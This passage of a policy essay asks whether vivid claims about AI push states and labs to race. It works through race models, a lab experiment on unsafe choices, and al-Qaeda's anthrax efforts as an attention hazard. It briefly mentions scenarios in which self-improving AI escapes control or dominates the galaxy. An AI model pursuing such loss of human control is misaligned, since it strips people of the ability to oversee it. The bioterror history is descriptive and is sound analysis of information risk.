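The best case that warnings about AI pushed states to compete rests on the Biden administration's October 2022 restrictions on China's access to advanced chips and the machines that make them. Paul Triolo writes in *A Costly Illusion of Control*, published in The Cairo Review, that officials in 2021 and 2022 were worried about the misuse of advanced AI in general, then narrowed their concern to China, as an authoritarian state that might misuse AI or reach AGI first. Some of the officials knew the warnings well. Transformer traces the key work on the controls to a small group that included Jason Matheny, who had earlier studied threats to human survival at Oxford.

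In terms of Karnofsky's two frames, these officials heard about the danger and still turned to the question of who would build AI first. A 2023 *Nature* editorial, which the AI Now Institute reposted, argued more generally that the spectre of an all-powerful machine makes nations compete to develop and control it, and that this benefits technology companies.

But companies that sold AI to the military were also pressing for action, and their case didn't depend on fear of human extinction. A national commission on AI, chaired by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, warned in 2021 that China's progress "should concern all Americans" and recommended tighter controls on chip-making equipment. Alexandr Wang, who ran the data company Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much as the United States on AI. The Pentagon's request for AI funding rose from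 about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. A government that heard all this might well restrict chips even if it had never heard of superintelligence.

The controls came a month before ChatGPT, and twenty months before the essay that people most often blame for bringing the race to Washington.

### "Situational Awareness" and the Manhattan Project

*Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner's essay from June 2024, argued that China's rulers would come to see how much AGI mattered, and that free countries might not survive losing a race for it. Aschenbrenner wanted a trillion-dollar programme of data centres and power stations to keep the United States ahead.

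Five months later the US-China Commission published its annual report. Its top recommendation, as quoted in Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. Some people who worry about AI immediately blamed Aschenbrenner. This was understandable, because the report came soon after his essay and had much the same message, and important people had been reading the essay. Ivanka Trump, who held no office, had shared it online.

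The commissioners publicly gave other reasons. Helberg cited history and China's supposed race. Michael Kuiken, another commissioner, told Axios (2025) that everyone seemed to be heading towards AGI and that the United States had to be "the first mover". He compared the project to the space race and the Apollo programme. Altman had already used the Manhattan Project comparison with Musk in 2015 and with intelligence officials in 2017, so it was not new in 2024. The commissioners may well have read *Situational Awareness* and found it persuasive. But the link is a guess based on timing and similar language, and both would look the same if the essay and the report had drawn on ideas already circulating in Washington.

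The Commission's report had little evidence for its claim about China, and Obsolete called that evidence "threadbare". This claim was the weak part of the Commission's case, and asking the commissioners how they knew it was true would have addressed the problem more directly than understating AI's capabilities to them.

The Trump administration then continued the race but dropped much of the belief in AGI. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". David Sacks, then the president's chief adviser on AI, said that winning meant having the world run on American technology instead of Chinese. This complicates the case for quieter claims about AI. If officials will race for market share as eagerly as for AGI, persuading them that AGI is far away won't stop them, although it may change what they race for.

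### The two endings of "AI 2027"

*AI 2027* is a detailed story about the near future that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and several colleagues published in April 2025. In it, the United States and China race to build AIs that improve themselves. Perry World House's *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* summarises the story's two endings with some scorn. In "Slowdown", safety measures lead to a benevolent AGI, and in "Race", AIs end up dominating the galaxy.

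*AI 2027* makes claims about AI's power that are at least as strong as those in *Situational Awareness*, and it also expects a contest with China. But it predicts a race without recommending one, and its "race" ending is the bad one. If the content of a claim determines how officials react, *AI 2027* should have made them more cautious.

In May 2025 Vice President JD Vance told Ross Douthat of the *New York Times* that he had read *AI 2027* and was worried. When Douthat asked whether the United States could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he didn't know. He said that if America paused and China didn't, Americans might find themselves "enslaved" to Chinese AI. A single interview doesn't show what he would have thought without reading the scenario, and he did not say that America must race. Still, his answer suggests that a frightening account of AI won't make someone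 cautious if they expect a rival to carry on. Altman and Musk had been in the same position in 2015, when they understood the danger and doubted that anyone could stop Google.

### Would winning help the winner?

Some critics of race talk accept that AI will be enormously powerful and that rivals may be hurrying, but argue that hurrying is a mistake anyway. Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, makes this case in a short essay, *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026), by separating what people are doing from what is in their interest. If a room of chess champions were playing fiercely when all the prizes were for checkers, a newcomer who wanted a prize would be foolish to copy them.

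Grace's main image is of several cities, each trying to drag a huge wooden horse through its gates before its enemies do the same. Nobody knows whether the horses hold treasure or soldiers, so the fact that other cities are pulling is no reason to want the biggest horse in your own town square. Grace thinks mistaking this situation for a race does real damage, because people use the supposed race to justify imposing enormous risks on others. They also use it to justify not negotiating, since they assume the other side has too much to gain from winning.

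In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) say that someone who wants to race must believe that AGI is feasible soon, that controlling it gives a decisive strategic advantage, that it matters a great deal who gets that advantage, and that somebody else is racing or will. They then describe the choice that two states face, using made-up scores for how good each outcome is for one of them.

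| | The rival holds back | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| You hold back | 3 | 0 |
| You race | 4 | 2, falling to 1 when the added risks count |

On these scores, each side does better by racing whatever the other does (4 beats 3, and 2 beats 0), so both race and end up worse off than if both had held back. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum then argue that a race is more dangerous than its supporters admit. It makes war and misuse more likely, leaves less time for laws and institutions to adapt, and undermines safety research. If AI develops twice as fast, safety researchers have half as long to study each generation of systems before the next one replaces it. Much of their work is also aimed at finding out when a system is dangerous, which is of little use to a state that won't stop. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum therefore lower the score for a race between both sides from 2 to 1.

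That isn't enough to change the answer, because 1 is still better than 0. The argument also works only if each side's choice affects the other's. If your rival has an 80% chance of racing when you race but only a 40% chance when you hold back, racing earns you 1.6 on average and holding back earns 1.8. If your racing raised the rival's probability only from 40% to 60%, racing would earn 2.2 and would be the better choice. With these scores, holding back is better when your racing would raise the rival's probability of racing by more than about 33 percentage points. The exact figure means little, since only the order of the scores is supposed to matter, but it shows that the dispute is about how strongly each side's choice affects the other's. Public claims matter because a government that announces it is racing for dominance gives its rival a reason to race, which makes the government's own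 restraint look less attractive.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum mention, but leave aside, the possibility that an uncontrolled AI might be worse for a country than a rival's victory. The bottom right-hand score could then fall below 0, in which case a state should hold back even if its rival is certain to race. Grace's image of the horse suggests this.

They also doubt that winning the race would give a state a decisive advantage. If each generation of AI is only somewhat better than the last, a state might need to be fifteen steps ahead rather than one. Such a lead would be hard to build, because spies can steal a model and competitors can train on its outputs. A desperate rival might even attack the data centres. Two law professors, Yonathan Arbel and Matthew Tokson, add in Lawfare that racing ahead often speeds up competitors too, because knowledge about AI leaks so easily. *‘Winning’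 AI Arms Races*, an essay on the website of the writer Gwern Branwen, asks supporters of a race what they would do after reaching AGI a year or two before China. The lead seems to gain them little if they would just stand by while China catches up.

The political scientist Sarah Kreps disagrees with part of this. In Perry World House's collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), she argues that developing AGI faster could make the world more stable by shortening the dangerous period before AGI, when nobody knows who is ahead. Rendall and colleagues also recognize this uncertainty, but their paper gives a reason to doubt that speed would resolve it. If one state's AI were visibly starting to improve itself very quickly, its rival would have more cause to strike and less time to find out what was going on.

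### Vivid claims and calls to slow down

Claims about AI's power were more dramatic in 2026 than ever before, but many of them came with calls for restraint. If such claims only pushed states to compete, 2026 should have been the worst year yet for competition between them.

On 28 July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems do the research that improves them. The signatories could hardly have made this request while playing down AI's ability to speed up AI research, because the request makes little sense to a reader who doesn't know about that ability.

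Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for a slowdown in September, though he opposes a general pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he proposed a law for the leading developers. It would require risk assessments and outside testing, put evaluators inside the laboratories and let the government block risky training. Developers would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

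Dario Amodei once argued for something close to a race. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, as Transformer recounts, he described a strategy in which democratic allies would develop AI quickly while keeping key chips from their rivals. He also wrote that AI cleverer than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields could arrive as early as 2026. He was therefore already making very large claims about AI when he wanted the democracies to hurry, and two years later he made them in support of slowing down.

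Reactions were mixed. According to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026), Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed the September call, even though some of them had long been trying to beat each other. President Trump, whom Rendall and colleagues quote from that same month, proclaimed "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and insisted that America was ahead of China and would stay there. David Sacks called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that big companies wanted rules to protect them from smaller ones. That suspicion has some basis, because a company near the front can gain from making everyone wait. But the waiting period would also hold back the leaders, who have much stronger models to use.

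In Britain, the prime minister, Andy Burnham, warned on 30 November that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. He called for countries to agree that humans must always keep control, according to the Prime Minister's Office in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). On the simplest version of the fear, such a warning should instead make a state hurry. Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. Britain has no leading position to defend, so it gives up less through restraint than the United States would. The compact, like Amodei's law, is still a proposal, and neither is yet evidence that vivid claims can slow anyone down.

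The content of a claim seems to matter more than how forcefully it is made, but what the listener already believes about rivals matters at least as much. An official who hears that AI will be powerful has a reason to hurry only if they believe that whoever builds it will control it and that rivals can't be persuaded to wait. When a speaker addresses neither point, listeners rely on their own assumptions, which in Washington have usually been about China. Toning down claims about AI's power leaves both assumptions in place.

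If Chinese leaders still doubt that AGI is near, a candid account from an American laboratory could change their minds. Rendall and colleagues give this worry some support. They think officials who dismiss superintelligence as science fiction are less likely to start a war to prevent it, although the same officials will also underestimate the danger of losing control. Beijing has already learned a good deal from published results, so the argument for understating capabilities applies mainly to what laboratories still keep private, such as how much their own AI is speeding up their research. Anyone trying to negotiate a slower pace would also need those figures.

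## Whether developers take more risks when they know how strong their rivals are

In the best-known mathematical model of an AI race, teams take more risks when they know their own strength and their rivals'. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which introduced the model, presents this as an example of an information hazard, where knowledge itself can be dangerous. Openness looks better in later models, mainly because they allow for luck or let developers watch each other and respond.

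### A race in which precautions cost speed

In the model, n teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, c − s, and the team with the highest score wins.

Only the winner's AI matters. It works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A working AI is worth 1 to the team that built it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everybody. A team that loses to a successful rival gets 1 − e, where e, or enmity, is how much a team minds another winning. The teams don't care who wins if e = 0, and they think a rival's success is as bad as a disaster if e = 1.

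The number μ measures how much skill matters compared with recklessness. A team that drops all its precautions adds at most 1 to its score. If μ is 10, that is too little to close most gaps between two teams, but if μ is 0.1, a sufficiently reckless team can always overtake a careful one.

Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own choice. They solve the model for three cases, in which teams know nobody's capability, only their own, or everyone's.

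Teams that know nothing are all in the same position, so they all choose the same s and each wins with probability 1/n. Suppose one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning, rather than losing to an equally safe rival, is worth s − (1 − e)s, which is es, so the team gains ε × es/μ. But it would have won anyway 1/n of the time, and in those cases the extra risk costs it ε/n. The teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost:

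es/μ = 1/n, which gives s = μ/(ne).

If μ/(ne) comes to more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. This is the formula in the paper.

Now suppose that everyone knows everyone's capability, and that the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can overtake only by choosing a safety just below s − Δ, which would earn it about s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it gets (1 − e)s. Overtaking is therefore not worthwhile if (1 − e)s is at least s − Δ, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e. The leader wants to be as safe as it can while still winning, so it chooses s = Δ/e, or complete safety if its lead is bigger than e, which also agrees with the paper. A leader that is barely ahead therefore takes more risks than one that is far ahead.

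A team that knows only its own capability c chooses s = c/(ne − e + 1), again up to a maximum of 1. Weak teams take more risks than strong teams, which are careful because they will probably win anyway.

If two teams with e = 1 and μ = 1 know nothing, each chooses a safety of 1/2 and the risk of disaster is 50%. If they know everything, the leader's safety equals its lead. The average gap between two numbers drawn at random between 0 and 1 is 1/3, so expected safety falls to 1/3 and the risk rises to about 67%. The leader takes more risk than it would have taken knowing nothing whenever its lead is less than 1/2, which happens in three races out of four. The other races become safer, because the leader discovers that it is far ahead.

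### Does it help to keep rivals in the dark?

In this example, developers would not reduce the risk by hiding their strength from each other. Teams that know only their own capability, c, choose a safety of c/2, and the winner's capability is 2/3 on average, so expected safety is again 1/3. All the extra risk comes from teams learning their own capability.

In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought that complete ignorance was close to the real situation in AI, since organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. A frontier developer in 2026 tests its own models constantly and can't return to that state. By keeping quiet, it can at most stop its rivals from learning its strength. The comparison that matters for understatement is therefore between teams that know only their own capability and teams that know everyone's. For two teams, the paper's formulas give these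 risks of disaster:

| Enmity and importance of skill | Teams know nothing | Teams know only their own capability | Teams know everyone's capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| e = 1, μ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| e = 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| e = 1, μ = 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| e = 0.5, μ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Secrecy between rivals reduces the risk when they are bitter enemies and skill matters a good deal. If teams know only their own capability, only weak teams take risks, so a risk-taker can win only when every team is weak. If they also know their rivals' capabilities, a strong team will take risks too when another is close behind. But with half the enmity and μ = 1, openness is safer than secrecy.

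Enmity often matters more than information. When μ = 1 and teams know everyone's capability, doubling enmity from 0.5 to 1 raises the risk from 42% to 67%. Talk of a race for dominance probably does harm by increasing enmity, since each side then minds more if the other wins. A warning that draws in another competitor would instead increase n, the number of teams. A third team would raise the risk in the top row from 67% to 75%, whether or not the teams knew each other's strength.

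The model also leaves out false beliefs. Its teams are either informed or aware that they are not, whereas understatement often leaves people with a wrong estimate. The same payoffs can show what might happen in that case. Suppose that e = 0.5 and Larkfield, the invented developer, leads its only rival by 0.4. If both know this, Larkfield chooses a safety of 0.8, and the risk is 20%. The rival chooses 0.4, which puts it just behind Larkfield, so Larkfield can't be any more careful without falling behind.

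Suppose Larkfield has understated its strength, and the rival thinks the lead is only 0.1. The rival expects Larkfield to choose a safety level of 0.2, so it chooses 0.1 to keep up. If Larkfield anticipates this, it has to cut its safety level to about 0.5 to stay ahead, and the risk rises to 50%. If Larkfield doesn't do this, it loses to a team that takes almost no precautions. Understatement by the rival would also do harm. If it made Larkfield believe its lead was 0.5, Larkfield would take full precautions, and the rival could then win with a safety level just under 0.6, making the risk about 40%.

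Other numbers could give other results, but a leader who plays down its lead may encourage a rival to think it can catch up. By the same reasoning, Larkfield could reduce the risk to about 10% by persuading its rival that Larkfield's lead was 0.5, although real attempts to exaggerate a lead have not always had that effect.

### When the stronger team can lose

In Armstrong and colleagues' model the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck. They consider two states, and the chance that the one with the higher score wins is

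1 / (1 + exp(−m × its lead in score)).

They call m the decisiveness of the race. At m = 0 each state has an even chance of winning, and as m grows without limit the model approaches the original. At m = 6, a state that scores 0.1 higher wins about 65% of the time, and one that scores 0.5 higher wins about 95% of the time.

More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting corners is more likely to pay off. Decisiveness also determines whether openness makes a race safer. When states learn each other's capabilities, some find they are far apart and compete less, while others find they are close and drop their precautions. In the example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, with enmity at 0.9 and μ at 1.44, states are safer knowing each other's strength unless decisiveness, m, is above about 6. Even in a very decisive race, the difference can be slight. For the same enmity and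 μ, Armstrong and colleagues' formulas, which leave out luck, give a risk of about 49% whether or not the teams know each other's strength.

Emery-Xu and colleagues expect high decisiveness when a new technology builds on an existing one and researchers know what extra effort will achieve. Scaling laws make frontier AI fit that description better than it did in 2013. This is a point in favour of secrecy, although nobody has measured decisiveness for AI.

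Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the model with Cold War history. In October 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages", hoping the Americans would decide they were too far behind to compete. The US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was well ahead, but the United States responded by building missiles quickly. By the time it learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 long-range missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. The researchers attribute this response to the lack of proof. The Americans thought they were behind but couldn't see by how much, so they behaved like a weak team that knows only its own strength.

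The public launch of Sputnik, the first satellite, showed the Americans that a close rival had overtaken them. They hurried and launched their own within four months. South Africa, by contrast, built nuclear weapons in secret from the 1970s and set off no race with its neighbours.

These cases fit the model, but they are a weak test of it. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose them as illustrations. The missile race and the space race also involved the same two countries in the same month, so the effects of the boast and the satellite are hard to separate. The cases do show that a false belief about a rival can be as dangerous as a true one. Emery-Xu and colleagues also quote Albert Einstein, who said after the war that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb if he had known the Germans would fail to build one.

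### Danger and bargaining

The teams in *Racing to the Precipice* know exactly how likely each level of safety is to end in disaster. They can't discover that AI is more dangerous than they thought, so the model can't show what a warning would do. They also choose only once, and they can't bargain, check on each other or punish a team that cheats. Armstrong and colleagues recognised part of this problem, noting that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust teams need to agree on a safer approach.

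*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds an agreement to the original model. Before the race, each firm promises to give away a fixed share of any enormous profits, and the promise takes effect only if every firm signs. Losing the race is then less bad for a firm, because part of the winner's profits goes to causes that the losing firm also values.

Suppose two firms with enmity e = 1 and μ = 1 each pledge half of such profits, and value a dollar given away at 60% of a dollar kept. By Bova and colleagues' formulas, the pledge lowers enmity to 0.625. If the firms know each other's strength when they race, the risk of disaster falls from 67% to about 49%. Each firm's expected payoff rises from about 0.17 to 0.28, so both have a reason to sign.

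Bova and colleagues find that once everyone's capabilities are known, firms often have reason to accept a wider range of pledges. Firms also rarely want to withdraw from a pledge they have already made, though one might expect the leader to. In their model, then, the information that makes an unregulated race more dangerous can also make an agreement more attractive. But the pledge has to be enforceable, and it would be hard to enforce against a company that has just built the most powerful technology in the world.

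A team that knows it is behind doesn't always become reckless. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) studies states that can wait until they learn how to make a technology safer. If the states are only moderately hostile to each other, or the state that is behind is not very capable, that state doesn't use the risky technology unless it catches up.

### Whether rivals can see each other slow down

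In January 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both said they would favour a pause if every competitor joined. Amodei added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. The economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh have since written two papers on when firms might slow down voluntarily.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms developing AI, each of which can change its speed at any time. Knowledge of how to make AI safe advances at a constant rate g, slower than the firms' top speed of 1. While the more advanced firm's AI is ahead of that knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would end all their profits. "Racing" means going at full speed, and "pacing" means keeping level with safety knowledge.

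The result depends on how dangerous racing is. Fudenberg and Koh measure this danger by the effective hazard, roughly the rate at which disasters would strike if both firms raced. Each firm's profits grow at a rate α as its own AI improves and shrink at a rate β as its rival's improves. If the effective hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms can't sustain pacing. If it is above (1 − g)α, pacing is stable and constant racing is not. Between these limits, the firms could settle into either.

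With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 1/2, the limits are 0.5 and 1. At a hazard of 0.9, both firms would prefer that both pace. But a firm whose rival is certain to race should race too, since slowing down alone would give up its lead for a short period of safety.

*Racing to the Precipice* leaves out how firms' beliefs about the danger affect whether they race. If two firms believe the hazard is 0.4 when it is 0.9, they will race even though both would be better off pacing. A developer that tells its rivals the danger is smaller than it is therefore removes their reason to slow down. By the same logic, honest evidence that AI is safer than people feared could also start a race.

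Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that each firm can hide its newest models for a delay L before releasing them. A firm that secretly speeds up gains a lead of L(1 − g) before its rival notices. The rival then starts racing too, but the cheat keeps its lead. A longer delay therefore makes cheating more tempting.

The firms can tolerate a longer delay when the danger is greater. Fudenberg and Koh's formula gives a maximum delay of about 0.09 units of time at a hazard of 0.6, and about 0.61 at a hazard of 0.9. These figures are based on the same values of α, β and g, the discount rate from one of their examples, and a hazard that stays constant above the safety line. At a hazard of 1 or more, the firms can pace however long the delay is. Secrecy does the most harm when the danger is serious enough to make pacing worthwhile but not so serious that a firm would pace regardless of its rival.

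A firm can therefore gain by showing its rivals its unreleased models, provided they do the same. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an outside evaluator, such as METR, could shorten the delay by working inside the company. METR's assessment of Anthropic in November 2026 drew on such internal data, though redactions limited what rivals could learn.

Their earlier paper shows that transparency can backfire. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) considers firms that race until they stop for good. Each firm learns that the other has stopped only after a random delay. If the news travels too slowly, the firms may race until disaster strikes, because a firm that stops can't count on its rival to follow in time. If it travels fast enough, both firms always stop eventually.

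Faster news can do harm when each firm suspects that its rival will never stop. A firm then loses less by waiting to see whether the rival stops first, and if both firms wait, neither stops. In one example, each firm thinks there is only about an 8% chance that its rival is reasonable. If news takes longer than about 2.3 units of time on average, the firms can still stop together. If it takes between about 0.56 and 2.3, they always race to disaster. If it takes less than about 0.56, stopping first becomes worthwhile when the rival is reasonable. Improving monitoring therefore makes the outcome worse at first and better later, but only between firms that already have very little faith in each other.

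In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) considers the extreme case in which every laboratory immediately publishes each of its findings about capabilities. None could then get ahead, and each would slow to the pace that a common rule would set. In Gan's main example, the dangerous final period of AI development lasts 69 months at that pace instead of 18. The figures are illustrative, and Gan took the 18 months from another group's scenario. Real laboratories publish late and selectively, and their findings reach foreign competitors who may publish nothing in return.

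Gan also distinguishes transparency about precautions from transparency about speed. In September 2026, six large AI and chip companies signed a White House accord that commits them to safety controls and audits but sets no limit on how fast they develop AI. In Gan's model, such an accord can reduce the risk at a given speed but does not slow the race, because each laboratory still gains as much as before from going faster.

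### How people behaved in an experimental race

All these results assume that developers calculate correctly. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in a simple race. They recruited 471 people online and paired them, with each person playing a company. Their main analysis covers 2,888 choices by 338 participants in 172 pairs.

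In every round, both players chose between safe and unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player forward one step, while an unsafe choice moved them one and a half steps and earned them more right away. The game lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won a large prize, but the more often the winner had chosen the unsafe option, the more likely they were to lose everything they had earned. That risk could reach 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the game.

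Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered two predictions, and the data supported neither. Players were no more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and more risk-tolerant players did not choose the unsafe option more often.

The result in the paper's title comes from a later, exploratory analysis. After a round in which both players had chosen the safe option, each step that a player was behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about 34% (coefficient 0.296, p = 0.048). Being one step behind would therefore raise a 50% chance of an unsafe choice to about 57%.

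The rival's last choice mattered more. If the rival had chosen the unsafe option, the odds that a player who had chosen safely would switch to it rose by about 83% (coefficient 0.607, p = 0.002). For a player with a 50% chance of switching, that would raise the chance to about 65%.

The finding about falling behind is fragile. It loses statistical significance if the analysis leaves out each player's first choice. It also reverses among players who had just made an unsafe choice while their rival played safe. In that group, players who were further ahead were, if anything, more likely to make an unsafe choice again. When Fernández Domingos and Han averaged over all these situations, being behind did not make unsafe choices more common. The finding that players responded to their rival's last move held up much better, but this is still a correlation, because each choice depended on everything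 that had happened earlier in the game.

The experiment also can't show whether knowing a rival's progress makes people reckless, because every player could see it. To test this, a researcher would have to hide the rival's progress from a random half of the pairs. Hiding the rival's choices from some pairs as well would show which kind of information matters more.

### Hiding a lead while proving restraint

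In these models, the information most likely to increase risk is who is ahead and by how much, especially when the rivals are close and hostile and a small lead is enough to win. Evidence that disaster is likely reduces it, as does evidence that the other side is keeping to a slower pace. The experiment gives some support to the point about pace, since players were less likely to choose the unsafe option when their rival had just played safe.

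Information about how much AGI could earn is also dangerous to share. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that once the market is large enough, firms race even though they should expect building AGI to leave them worse off. A developer who wants to warn its rivals without spurring them to race would therefore do better to describe what could go wrong than what the winner would earn.

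Rivals may learn several of these things from a single fact. Larkfield's doubled research speed is evidence of both its lead and the danger, and if the companies had agreed on a limit, it would also show whether Larkfield was complying. An evaluator could see the figure in confidence and tell rivals only whether Larkfield was within the limit. Rivals might still try to guess the figure, but they would have less reason to assume the worst.

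## How publicity about a danger can attract people who want to use it

Rival developers already want to build powerful AI, so what they learn from each other mostly affects how fast they go. But someone who wants to hurt people may not know what weapon to look into, and can learn this from a loud public warning. This is an attention hazard, in which pointing people to facts that are already public causes harm. Most of the evidence for it concerns biological weapons.

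### From alarm to attempt

A group that plans violence has far more options than it can investigate. It already knows about guns and explosives, but many alternatives would take months of study before anyone knew whether they worked. Public alarm shortens the search. When officials keep saying that a weapon could kill thousands and that almost anybody could make it, they answer the group's first two questions, and their access to scientists and spies makes them credible. The group then has someone read about the weapon. If it seems promising, the group looks for money, a specialist and materials, and eventually tries to make it.

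Publicity about a weapon often doesn't lead to an attack. The group may already know about the weapon, in which case the warning changes nothing. It may also not want to kill indiscriminately. Milton Leitenberg (2005), in *Assessing the Biological Weapons and Bioterrorism Threat*, cites the terrorism specialist Yoram Schweitzer, who thinks many groups hold back because they depend on a state, on supporters at home or on opinion abroad, or because they want to survive. A group that does want the weapon may lack the skill to make it or a way to get the materials.

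An example with invented numbers shows how much these obstacles matter. Suppose 100 violent groups hear a warning about a weapon. Twenty of them want to kill on a large scale, and 10 of those 20 had never considered the weapon. If one in ten of those 10 groups could find a capable specialist, and one in ten of the groups with a specialist could then get the materials, the warning would lead to 0.1 working weapons on average. If the weapon needed no specialist, the average would be one.

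The historical record also suggests that most attempts fail. *Historical Trends Related to Bioterrorism* (Tucker, 1999) describes a database of incidents that the Monterey Institute compiled from public sources. It contained 55 terrorist events involving biological agents between 1960 and 1999, many of them hoaxes. Only one hurt anybody. In 1984, a cult in Oregon contaminated restaurant salad bars and gave 751 people food poisoning, but nobody died.

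### Al-Zawahiri's memo

After American-led forces entered Afghanistan in 2001, Alan Cullison, a *Wall Street Journal* reporter, bought two computers in Kabul from a seller who said they came from the office of Muhammad Atif, al-Qaeda's military chief. One file was a message to Atif from Ayman al-Zawahiri, Osama bin Laden's deputy, dated 15 April 1999. René Pita and Rohan Gunaratna quote it in an article for the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point.

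Al-Zawahiri had been reading a book about biological weapons. He noted that the enemy had been thinking about them since before the First World War. But he wrote that al-Qaeda "only became aware of them when the enemy drew our attention to them" by repeatedly voicing concern that people could make them simply, with easily available materials. He thought they were as destructive as nuclear weapons and wanted to find a specialist.

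"The enemy" may have been William Cohen, the US defence secretary, who held up a five-pound bag of sugar on television in November 1997 and said that the same amount of anthrax, spread over Washington, would kill half the city's people. Leitenberg calls this claim greatly exaggerated. A photograph of Cohen with the sugar was allegedly also found in Afghanistan.

Al-Qaeda's programme, code-named "Yogurt", began in May 1999 with a budget of $2,000 to $4,000. Leitenberg thinks this money went towards a chemical weapon, and al-Zawahiri soon called it "wasted effort and money". To work on anthrax, al-Qaeda used a Pakistani microbiologist who travelled in Europe, complained of a lack of funds and failed to obtain a strain that causes disease. Al-Zawahiri dismissed him in 2000. His successor, Yazid Sufaat, had a bachelor's degree and worked in a laboratory in Kandahar for only a few months before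 the invasion forced him out.

Sources disagree about how close al-Qaeda came to having a biological weapon. A US presidential commission concluded in 2005 that the programme had been "extensive" and "well-organized". It mentioned reports that al-Qaeda had grown a dangerous agent, but it wasn't sure that they were reliable. Harmouch (2025), in *Al-Qaeda and WMD Terrorism*, goes further and writes that the two scientists did obtain anthrax strains and that only the invasion stopped them. Harmouch runs a security consultancy, which gives her an interest in the threat being taken seriously. Leitenberg went through the declassified letters and found no sign that al-Qaeda had obtained any bacterial cultures by the time the letters were written. If Harmouch is right, the programme was more dangerous than its budget suggests, though al-Qaeda never carried out a biological attack.

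### Would al-Qaeda have looked anyway?

Lewis and colleagues state as fact that American worry prompted al-Qaeda's programme. The memo is good evidence that al-Zawahiri believed something like this, since he was writing privately to a colleague and had no obvious reason to credit American officials with the idea. But he was describing how he came to notice the weapons, and he could hardly know what al-Qaeda would have done if Cohen had stayed quiet.

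Al-Qaeda's leaders wanted weapons of mass destruction before they took up anthrax. When they formalised the organisation in the early 1990s, they included a committee for such weapons, and Harmouch reports that they paid $1.5 million for uranium in Sudan during that decade. In 1998, after Cohen's television appearance but before the memo, bin Laden called acquiring these weapons a religious duty. Rolf Mowatt-Larssen, who led the CIA's work on this threat, suggests in a paper for Harvard's Belfer Center that anthrax was probably a substitute for a nuclear bomb that al-Qaeda doubted it could get. If so, American alarm helped steer al-Qaeda towards anthrax after its leaders had already decided to seek weapons of mass destruction.

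George Tenet, who ran the CIA at the time, gave another explanation. He thought al-Qaeda's interest began after March 1995, when the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway and killed 12 people. News of the attack also publicized the danger, but officials could not have prevented that by playing down the danger in their own statements.

Aum is also the best comparison case. It tried to make biological weapons between 1990 and 1994, before American officials began their loudest warnings, so it evidently didn't need them. It had far more money than al-Qaeda, more technical resources, and more protection from official interference because of its religious status. Even so, Tucker counts ten attempts by Aum to spread biological agents, all of which failed. If al-Qaeda would have started two years later without the alarm, in the spring of 2001, then on Leitenberg's account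 the alarm gave it two extra years of unsuccessful work.

In the memo, al-Zawahiri also mentioned the enemy's fear that the weapons were simple to make, which shows that this part of the message appealed to him. Al-Qaeda found out that they weren't simple to make. Bostrom's concept of an information hazard covers only true information, so it doesn't apply to this false claim. An official who had said that biological weapons were terrible, but that a rich cult with trained scientists had failed to make them work, would have given the public a fairer warning and al-Qaeda less encouragement.

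### Leitenberg's case against the threat talk

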